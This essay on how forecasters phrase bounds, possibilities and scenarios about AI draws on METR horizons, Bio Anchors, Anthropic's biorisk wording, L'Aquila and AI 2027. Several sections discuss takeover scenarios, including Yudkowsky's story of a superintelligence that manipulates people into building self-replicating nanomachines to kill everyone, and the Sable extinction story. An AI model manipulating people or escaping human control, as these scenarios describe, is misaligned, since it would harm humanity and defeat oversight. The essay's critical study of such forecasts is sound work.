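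METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

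If a working week is 40 hours, the result is at the upper end of Cotra's January range and well below her 100 hours, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. The May statement of "at least 16 hours" was compatible with both 17 hours and 200, and only harder tasks could narrow that range.

Models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A minimum measured on software tasks with checkable answers is therefore not a minimum for work that depends on judgement, and a writer who quotes it needs to name the kind of task.

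### Bio Anchors: a bound or a best guess?

METR knew which kind of bound it was giving, but the long dispute over Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, was partly about whether the report's central number was a bound at all.

Cotra asked how much computing power it would take to train an AI model as big as the human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. She used several comparisons with biology, the most demanding being all the computation done by animals during evolution. She then estimated how fast hardware and algorithms would improve and how much developers would be willing to spend. From these estimates she calculated a probability distribution for when transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would arrive, with a median near 2050.

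In his "bounding, not pinpointing" defence of the report, Karnofsky accepted that AI would almost certainly not be built in the way the calculation assumes, and argued from what people would be able to afford. By 2060, on Cotra's figures, developers could afford to train models ten times the size of the brain on tasks that need enormous computation for a single attempt. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as evolution used. Other obstacles might remain, but people would have had 40 or 80 years to work on them. His limits for 2036 were one of three sets:

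| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Probabilities he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | About 33–90% |

These bounds apply to probabilities and set no firm limit on the date. He also set the 50% below his natural reading of the evidence, because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof. He wrote that he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, a phrase he normally equates with 60–65%.

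Yudkowsky argued against the bounding argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). In one of the essay's imagined dialogues, a speaker for Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Cotra wrote the report, suggests that the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound on the computing power needed. Yudkowsky replies that this would follow only if the assumed method worked. He suspected that scaled-up versions of the AI designs of the time would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in which case the estimated computing power might not be enough. He also expected the first AI with general human-level ability to use some other method, whose requirements Cotra's figures would not describe.

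The imagined opponent then objects that Yudkowsky also thinks 2050 is too late. If AI will probably arrive sooner, 2050 seems to work as a soft upper bound after all. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some force and separates his two claims. He holds that the biological calculation provides very little information about the date, and he expects AI before 2050 because of his own, independent view of it.

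A value can turn out to lie below a stated maximum even though the argument for the maximum was bad, so it helps to check the two separately. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's calculation could not provide an upper bound unless some method would work with that much computing power. Karnofsky's reply, that researchers would have decades to find one, is plausible, but it comes from general reasoning about research, not from the biological comparisons.

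Karnofsky considered his reading of the report as a bound consistent with its text, but Cotra had described the output as a "rough central estimate", which made that reading harder to see. Readers who took the median near 2050 as her best guess were following her description.

The difference has grown more important as forecasts have moved earlier. By 2022, Cotra had brought her median forward to about 2040. Lifland and colleagues now expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. That is not yet transformative AI, but if they are right, it is hard to imagine transformative AI taking until 2050. The year 2050 now looks much too late as a central estimate, though it has not been proved wrong as an upper bound.

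In Karnofsky's range for 2036, the minimum of "at least 10%" still looks correct, but his difficulty in sympathising with anyone above 50% does not. However, the minimum would be just as correct if the right figure had been 95% all along, and anyone who planned around 10% would then have been badly unprepared. That it still looks correct is therefore weak evidence that it was a good guide.

### A range that became a ceiling

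Readers of the IPCC's 2007 report mistook the top of an ordinary range for a maximum. The report's models projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to model it.

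The report stated the exclusion beside the numbers, and the synthesis report later that year also said that it gave neither a best estimate nor an upper bound. Many readers still treated 59 centimetres as the most the sea could rise. The IPCC's 2001 range had gone up to 88 centimetres, so the lower number could even look like good news, although the two ranges did not cover the same uncertainties.

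The caveat was accurate, but it left readers with a precise number for the part that scientists could calculate and no usable number for the rest. The summary for policymakers did say that if the ice flow increased in step with global temperature, the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres, and that larger values could not be excluded. Somebody who copied only "18–59 cm" into a plan for a sea wall left out the caveat, the possible increase and the warning about larger values.

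Later IPCC reports show that the missing part mattered. The 2013 report, which allowed for rapid ice flow, projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres for the last two decades of the century. In 2021, the IPCC wrote that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, although it had low confidence in that figure.

Readers can mistake the top of a partial forecast of AI's effects for a maximum. Suppose a model estimates that AI will raise annual economic growth by 1 to 3 percentage points by automating existing office work, and leaves out any effect of AI on research. The 3 points are the high estimate for office automation alone. If the writer reports that AI will raise growth by "up to 3 points", readers will take that as the most AI could do.

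### A pattern for stating a bound

Before publishing "at least" or "at most", a writer should work out what stops the value from going further. There are three common answers, and they fail in different ways:

| Kind of bound | What supports it | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | A calculation from other figures | One of the figures is wrong | At least a 10% chance of losing control of AI, given a 50% chance of automated research and a 20% risk if it happens |
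| Statistical | The variation in a sample | The sample is unlucky, or the error is of a kind the interval doesn't cover | A Mythos horizon of at least 8.5 hours |
| Limit of measurement | The range in which a test is reliable | The result near the limit is noisy, so the true value may lie on the other side | A Mythos horizon of at least 16 hours |

Karnofsky's "at least 10%" was the lowest probability he found reasonable. That makes it a personal judgement, like Hubinger's ">10%", so it doesn't belong in the table. Judgements like these are legitimate bounds as long as the writer labels them as judgements. The label is needed because nobody can check them against a calculation or a test.

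The published statement then needs to give the bound, what kind of bound it is, a best estimate or the reason there isn't one, and what the bound doesn't cover. The last is easy to forget. For a range, it may be a process that the model omits, and for a test, it may be every kind of work that the test didn't include.

The Mythos result could have read: "We estimate a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks. Our test can't reliably measure horizons longer than that, and we give no best estimate because only five of our tasks are that long. The 95% confidence interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, so the true figure may be below 16 hours. The interval doesn't account for errors in our measurements of how long the tasks take people."

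The most important change to the sea-level range is to put the exclusion before the top number: "Excluding any further acceleration in ice flow, models project a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres. Faster ice flow could take the total above 59 centimetres, so 59 is not a maximum. We can't yet say how much higher the total could be."

In the worked example, the writer has a best estimate and should state it first. Her minimum is useful mainly to readers who accept her view of the fast case but distrust her 4% for the slow one. She could write, "I think there is about a 12% chance that people lose control of AI by the end of 2040. Even if the risk were zero without mostly automated AI research by 2030, my other two figures would still make it 10%."

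## Saying that something is possible or cannot be ruled out

"AI could wipe out humanity" doesn't include a probability, so readers supply their own, and experiments suggest that it will often be far too high. A bound such as "at least 10%" gives readers a number, even if some of them misuse it.

### What speakers mean by "can" and what readers hear

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how long a sample of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences with "will" or "can". People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, the longest time in the sample. They also used "can" for the most extreme value when the outcomes were unwelcome.

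"Possible" works like "can". Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, gave 50 people bar charts of battery life, weight loss on a diet and the shrinkage of jeans. Between 73% and 77% completed "It is possible that…" with the highest value on the chart, and most added "up to". The highest value in such charts typically accounts for only 5–10% of cases. But 43 students who read that it was "possible" that a battery would last 3 hours took the speaker to mean a probability of 53% on average.

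The same person can call an unlikely outcome "possible" but take the word to mean that the outcome is fairly likely. In a study that Juanchich and colleagues cite, participants looked at a distribution of future sea levels and chose 45 centimetres, which had a 10% frequency, as a "possible" rise, then put its probability at 50%. Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found that people also used "could" and "may" for the top of a range in climate forecasts, but still believed that such outcomes had a substantial chance.

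An economist who writes that "AI could replace 40% of office jobs by 2035" may mean that 40% is the most she can imagine. Many of her readers will think she is giving that outcome about a 50% chance.

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski (2026), in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes a much larger test, an online quiz about probability phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated these figures from the answers of 5,174 people:

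| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |

In a quiz about probability words, people split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, so changing "could" to "might" does not make a claim sound more cautious. People disagreed more about "realistic possibility" than about any other phrase in the quiz, although British intelligence analysts officially use it to mean a 40–50% probability. Most participants were educated English speakers who chose to take the quiz, and other readers may disagree even more.

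People's tendency to name extreme values depends on the probability phrase they use. When Juanchich and colleagues let 114 British participants choose both the phrase and the value, only 15% of the sentences named an extreme value, and most described the middle of the chart. In later experiments, people judged predictions of the most frequent outcome more useful but extreme predictions more interesting, which may be one reason extremes do well in headlines.

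Readers may be especially likely to overestimate the risks they are warned about. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkukova and Teigen) reports experiments on advertising in which people thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than a product's intended benefits.

The writer in the worked example puts the chance of losing control of AI by 2040 at 12%. If she writes only that it "could happen", the typical answer in Kucharski's quiz suggests that her readers will take this to mean a 40% chance, more than three times her figure.

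### Two meanings of "cannot be ruled out"

Teigen calls "it cannot be ruled out" too indeterminate to be useful, citing Barnes's *Making Intelligence Analysis More Intelligent* (2016). This is partly because experts use the phrase in two ways. American intelligence estimates have carried a note that "we cannot rule out" refers to an improbable or remote event whose consequences make it worth mentioning. A scientist who writes it after an inconclusive test means that the test has left the question open, so the probability might be 2% or 60%.

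Saying that an outcome "cannot be ruled out" does no harm when a stated probability limits how likely readers can take it to be. Teigen suggests that a climate scientist could give a 90% probability that the sea will rise by 60–90 centimetres and add that a lower or higher rise cannot be ruled out. Readers can then see that the outcomes outside the range have a combined probability of 10%.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

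In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included better protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers. The company's policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

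In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required" for Opus 4. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the ASL-3 safeguards and introduced them as a precaution. It was still testing the model and might return to the lower level. It had, however, ruled out the need for the next level up, ASL-4.

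This wording is careful, and it makes clear what Anthropic could not rule out: that the model needed the safeguards. Yet it leaves out how probable the company thought that was, and readers can't work this out from the decision. Suppose the safeguards cost C, going without them when they are needed would cost L, and they prevent that loss entirely. If p is the probability that they are needed, then introducing them is worthwhile whenever

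p × L > C.

If L is 100 times C, that means any probability above 1%. A company that put the probability at 2% would make the same announcement as one that put it at 90%.

TIME had the story first, in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The headline is defensible, but "triggers" suggests that the model had crossed a line. The opening sentence cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that the newest models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists" to make biological weapons. Readers learn only in the sixth paragraph that Anthropic was not certain. Kaplan then explains, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Perrigo reported him fairly, and Kaplan had himself said that the company's modelling suggested such an attack "might be possible". But a reader who stopped after the first sentence would not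 have known that it said "might" because Anthropic had been unable to rule the capability out.

### Did the tests support the decision?

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests that eight AI companies had published or failed to publish. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models can help amateurs make biological weapons. They also concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding its safeguards.

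The two conclusions are compatible because the tests are much better at ruling out danger than at demonstrating it. A model that does badly on questions about laboratory work probably can't help much in a laboratory, but one that does well may still be of little help, because a written test doesn't measure hands-on skill or access to equipment. By 2025 the best models scored near the top of most public tests, so the tests could no longer provide reassurance, and there was no replacement that could show real danger.

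Ho and Berg also complained that outsiders couldn't interpret some of Anthropic's thresholds. Readers learn little from "we could not rule it out" if they can't tell what result would have ruled it out. In one trial, the company set the threshold for concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not explained the scale.

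Four months after the release, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) added some of what was missing. It placed the danger among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged in a footnote that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the size of the risk. It described trials in which people with access to Claude wrote better plans than people with only the internet, and a laboratory study of eight people that found no evidence that Claude helped.

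"Low-probability" here describes a catastrophe. The probability that the model had passed the company's threshold could have been much higher, because a catastrophe also requires somebody to attempt one, get past the safeguards and succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is over the threshold and, if it is, a 1% chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by that route is 0.5%. "We can't rule out that the model is dangerous" could refer to the 50% or the 0.5%, and a reader who confuses them will be wrong by a factor of 100.

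### "Treat as" and "judge that"

Anthropic has since changed both its policy and its wording. It now uses two thresholds. CB-1 is for models that could significantly help people with basic training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The table shows how Anthropic described three models in 2026.

| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 |
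|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June | "treat" the model as having these capabilities | Does not cross the threshold, but a "much less clear" judgment than before |
| Claude Opus 5, July | "treat the model as having" them | Does not have them |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | "judge that the model has" them | Falls short, "with some uncertainty" |

In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, Anthropic conceded that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the first threshold. "We therefore treat" is a good way to continue because it expresses a decision while leaving the belief uncertain. Anthropic called the risk remaining after its safeguards "low but still not negligible" for known weapons and "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty" for new ones.

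Anthropic kept "treat" for Opus 5 in July, but the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 uses "judge that the model has" instead. The new wording makes a stronger claim, but a reader of the summary can't tell whether the evidence had become stronger or somebody had tidied the sentence. An organisation that repeats wording from one report to the next should explain any change to it, because some readers will compare the reports.

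Others quickly dropped these distinctions when they repeated the claims. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on an online forum, says Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 "meets" the first threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, reports that Anthropic found the model "unable" to replace rare experts, but leaves out the uncertainty. Both are by people who follow the subject closely. Anthropic's own product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, simply tells customers that capabilities like these "could be misused".

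Calling a risk "low" can also suggest a higher probability than the writer intends. According to Teigen, students and doctors take a "low risk" in medicine to mean a probability of about 5–10%. Few people would call a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack low, and Anthropic presumably means far less, but it would have to give a number to make that clear.

### When an example stands in for the claim

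A writer can also argue that something is possible by describing one way it could happen. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky told a short story in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, kills everyone. The AI persuades people to help it build microscopic machines, which copy themselves, spread around the world and strike everyone at once. He called this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find a more effective method.

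In the 2023 essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal surveyed research on building diamond-like structures atom by atom. He found that experimenters were very far from building anything like Yudkowsky's machines, and doubted that even a very capable AI could build them without a great deal of laboratory work. Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that an AI wouldn't need this particular technology.

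If titotal is right, this route will not be open to an AI soon, but another one still could be. How much his argument weakens the claim that some route will be open soon depends on why this one fails.

Suppose an AI has ten independent ways to defeat humanity, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If somebody proves that one is impossible, the figure falls only to 1 − 0.9^9, or 61%. But if the proof also shows that inventing any new weapon takes years of experiments that people would notice, and this cuts the chance of each of the other nine working to 2%, the figure falls to 1 − 0.98^9, or 17%.

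An objection to the chemistry of diamond is of the first kind, while the objection that intelligence can't replace slow experiments is of the second kind and is the more important part of titotal's case. Critics should make clear which kind of objection they are making, and a defender who answers only the first kind has not answered the critic.

Yudkowsky also commits himself to more by writing "lower-bound" than he would by writing "for example". A lower bound on what a superintelligence could do needs at least one method that works. If the method in the story doesn't work, the story sets no lower bound, even if a superintelligence could kill everyone in some other way. He could instead argue that nobody can predict a chess engine's moves but anybody can predict that it will beat them. That argument needs no example, but it does need some reason to think that being cleverer is as much of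 an advantage in the real world as it is in chess, and many of his critics doubt that.

Some of the confusion comes from the grammar. Yudkowsky introduced the story as an account of how such an intelligence "would" kill everyone, and told it in the present tense. Readers who missed "lower-bound" had good reason to think they were reading a prediction.

### The story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

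Yudkowsky and Soares labelled their example more clearly in their 2025 book. Its middle part, titled "One Extinction Scenario", follows an AI called Sable from its training to the end of humanity. They argue elsewhere in the book that the outcome is easy to predict but the route is not, so they don't expect events to follow the story.

Reviewers mostly understood this but still judged the argument partly by the story, which is unsurprising since it runs for three chapters. Scott Alexander, who had co-written *AI 2027*, complained that the story sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction, and he questioned the sudden technical advance that sets events off. In the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the book's whole case depends on AI improving in a sudden leap, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky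 and Soares also work, replied that the case does not need such a leap.

Collier and Harms disagree about which parts of the story the argument relies on, and calling it "one scenario" doesn't settle that. A writer can prevent much of this dispute by adding two sentences after the example, one saying what could change without affecting the conclusion and the other saying what could not. For the Sable story, they might read: "The company, the technical advance and the weapon are inventions, and others would do as well. If people could reliably notice and correct an AI's aims before it became too powerful to stop, our argument would fail." Readers then know which objections matter. A detailed story can also persuade people more than its evidence justifies, but that is a separate problem.

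### L'Aquila: a low risk heard as no risk

The opposite misreading can kill people. By the end of March 2009, small tremors had been shaking L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months. A local technician was alarming residents with earthquake predictions based on radon gas, a method seismologists did not accept. On 31 March, Italy's Major Risks Commission, which advises the government, met in the city.

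According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake like the one that destroyed L'Aquila in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, but that nobody could rule it out absolutely. His statement was accurate, but it was no use to people deciding whether to sleep at home.

Residents heard a different message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the national Civil Protection Department. Before the meeting, he told a television interviewer that scientists saw "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. The claim about energy was wrong. Small tremors release far too little to prevent a large earthquake, and a cluster of them makes one somewhat more probable.

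In the early hours of 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Many families in L'Aquila used to go outside after a tremor. Relatives of the dead later testified that official reassurance had persuaded the victims to stay indoors that night.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge convicted them over a superficial assessment of the risk and the false reassurance that followed, not for failing to predict the earthquake. Much of the world's press nevertheless reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict it. None of them had gone to prison, because they could appeal. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths, because of what he had told the public, but reduced his sentence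 to a suspended two years. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

The experts' acquittal doesn't make "unlikely, but we can't rule it out" good advice. Suppose the normal chance of a major earthquake in a given week is 1 in 20,000, and a cluster of tremors multiplies it by 100, to 1 in 200. An earthquake is still very unlikely, but it is a hundred times as likely as usual. People who hear only one of these facts will either go back to bed or perhaps leave the city. If they hear both, a family in an old stone house can decide to sleep in the car for a few nights, while a family in a modern building stays where it is.

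When a company that tests an AI model says "we found no evidence that the model is dangerous," it may have tested thoroughly and found nothing, or it may not have looked very hard. Anthropic's laboratory study of eight people found no evidence that Claude helped, and the company rightly added that a study this small was not strong evidence either way.

### A pattern for possibilities

A writer who wants to warn of something that might happen should answer four questions:

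1. What did anyone test or observe?
2. What does the result exclude, and what does it leave open?
3. How probable do the authors think the danger is?
4. Why act now, or why not?

For a model like Opus 4, the answer might read as follows (the probabilities are invented): "We tested whether the model helps people with basic training to plan an attack with a known weapon. It helped them more than the internet did. The results rule out the most serious level of danger in our policy, but we can't tell from them whether this help would be enough outside a test. We think there is about a 40% chance that the model is over our threshold, and less than a 1% chance that somebody uses it to cause a catastrophe in the next year. We are adding safeguards now because adding them unnecessarily would do far less harm than wrongly leaving them out."

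Organisations omit the third answer most often, sometimes because they don't know it. In that case, they can explain how low the probability would have to be before they changed their minds: "We can't say whether the chance is 5% or 60%, but we would add these safeguards even at 2%." This doesn't commit them to an estimate, and readers learn much more from it than from "as a precaution".

Using the same invented odds, officials in L'Aquila could have said: "We can't tell from the tremors whether a large earthquake is coming, and they don't make one less likely. The chance this week is about 1 in 200, which is low but far higher than usual. If your house is old or damaged, sleeping elsewhere for a few nights is a sensible precaution."

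The writer in the worked example has no test to report and should say so: "Nobody has found a way to test whether people will keep control of much more capable AI systems. We control today's systems, but that doesn't show whether we will control those. I think there is about a 12% chance that we lose control by the end of 2040. I would start work on preventing it now, because the research may take years and we may not get a second attempt."

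## Telling a scenario as a story

Readers who hear that AI might escape human control usually want to know how. A story is more useful to them than a percentage because it shows how one event leads to the next. But it also tends to make those events seem more probable than they are, even when the writer states in the first line that it is only a scenario.

### Why imagined events seem more likely

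Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the other group did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. In his 1978 paper, Carroll suggested that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily it comes to mind, and that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily.

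Derek Koehler reviewed this line of research in 1991 and concluded that people become more confident in a hypothesis just by treating it as true for a while. While they do so, they see the problem in terms of the hypothesis, interpret evidence to fit it and look for more evidence that fits. Somebody reading a story about AI in 2027 does much the same, although most of the experimental tasks were far shorter than a published scenario.

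The effect depends on the story being easy to picture. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. When the symptoms were vague and hard to imagine, the students judged the disease less likely than people who hadn't tried to imagine it. A badly told scenario may therefore make its outcome seem less likely, but the scenarios that spread are usually well told.

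### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Every detail a writer adds to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to be true, but readers often feel that the detail makes the story more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known example, they described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

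Some of those students may have been following Grice's maxims and taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, since the other option was "bank teller and feminist". But more than half still chose "bank teller and feminist" when Tversky and Kahneman changed the alternative to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement".

Another of their experiments avoids the problem and is closer to AI forecasting. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Each analyst saw only one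 version, so none could read one as excluding the other. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, and analysts who had to think of their own reasons apparently found the break harder to believe.

### Ten steps at 80%

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. A reader who checks them one at a time will find nothing to object to. The chance that they all happen is

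0.8^10 = 0.107, or about 11%.

| Steps so far | Chance that all have happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |

To make the whole story as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

The same arithmetic explains why stories tend to run too fast. Suppose each of the ten steps takes one month, or six if it is delayed, and has a 20% chance of delay. A writer who always chooses the most probable next step will leave out every delay and tell a story that lasts ten months. That is the most probable single sequence, but it has only an 11% chance of happening. On average there are two delays, which bring the total to 20 months, and there is a 62% chance of at least two.

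Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he thought that adding a few strange events would make the story more realistic overall but less realistic in its details, because those particular events were unlikely to happen. He also predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished it had included a more prominent warning about this.

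Critics can misuse multiplication too. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supposed that the story's darker ending needs eight developments, gave each a 5% chance, assumed they were independent, and got about 4 in 100 billion. He called the 5% generous. But the developments are not independent, since most of them become much easier once AI can do AI research. If the first has a 5% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is about 1%, more than 200 million times higher. Both figures cover only this route, and AI could become dangerous by many others.

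### What the authors of AI 2027 meant by 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. In the version where nobody slows down, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best human AI researchers in August, and it far outperforms people at every mental task by December.

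Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who wrote most of the lively parts, explained the choice of year in the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He raised the question of whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began, 2027 was still his mode, and changing the scenario "would be annoying". Alexander suggested thinking of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which means there are about four chances in five that events will move more slowly.

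This statement was clear, but it was in a blog post, and readers of the scenario itself found other descriptions. The foreword gave "predictive accuracy" as the goal. A box inside the story described the speed of progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess", though it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. So the pace after January 2027 was close to a median, while the starting date was a mode. Only a footnote mentioned the later medians.

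Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors in the first few weeks, and most of those visitors probably didn't also read the footnote and the launch post.

### The newspapers and the correction

Inc.'s article is the most extreme misreading. A blog apparently reposted it under the headline *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026). In that copy, the article begins by stating that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027", and later reports that the authors were "going back on their predictions". The world does not end in April 2027 in the scenario. By Alexander's summary, AI might move against humans as early as 2030, and only if its aims had gone wrong.

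In its correction of January 2026, the AI Futures Project sorted the errors by newspaper:

| Error | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of 2027 | Guardian, Inc., Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with a new model's output at median settings | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians | Washington Post |
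| Taking the forecast on the group's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The second error is harder to spot than the third. If a forecaster sets each of a model's many uncertain inputs to its median and runs the model once, the resulting date can differ a good deal from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs. The newspapers had compared a mode with the date from one such single run, which was not quite a median.

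### How the forecasts moved

The articles were right that the authors now expected AGI later. These were their medians:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

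The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed the trend, moving Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At that point Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

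The large change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under their most aggressive model from August, the chance of this by November was less than 4%. On this one measure, the world was five months ahead of the scenario. All the authors now expected AI able to replace the best researchers in 2027, unless there was a deliberate slowdown, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

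These updates use three different milestones, so readers should check what each date refers to before subtracting one from another. The November title left out the condition about a slowdown, and its last words, "After All", wrongly suggest that the authors had expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 from the start. They had spent January correcting that reading. If the explosion does come in 2027, many people will credit them with predicting it in 2025, although they thought then that events would probably move more slowly than in their story.

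### Did the presentation invite the misreading?

Critics have blamed the title, the choice of year and the technical appendices. Yudkowsky thought the title gained attention in 2025 but would lose credibility in 2027. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. Kokotajlo's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 predictions, "What 2026 Looks Like". Looking back, he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than "AI 2027".

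On an online forum, one reader called it "a bit disingenuous" to choose the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. Lifland answered that using the most likely year is fine if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about the choice. He added that rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. On Alexander's description, 2027 falls within that range. It is harder to argue that the team was open enough, and Lifland has since conceded that it probably should have made its uncertainty about dates clearer at the launch.

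The appendices caused a less obvious problem. Marcus complained that the scenario was a thriller made to look like science, with interactive graphs and many citations. He also pointed out that only one of the three forecasts in the appendix on dates gave even a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027.

The physicist titotal went through the code behind that appendix. In one of its two main growth curves, the length of task that AI can do first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

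4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

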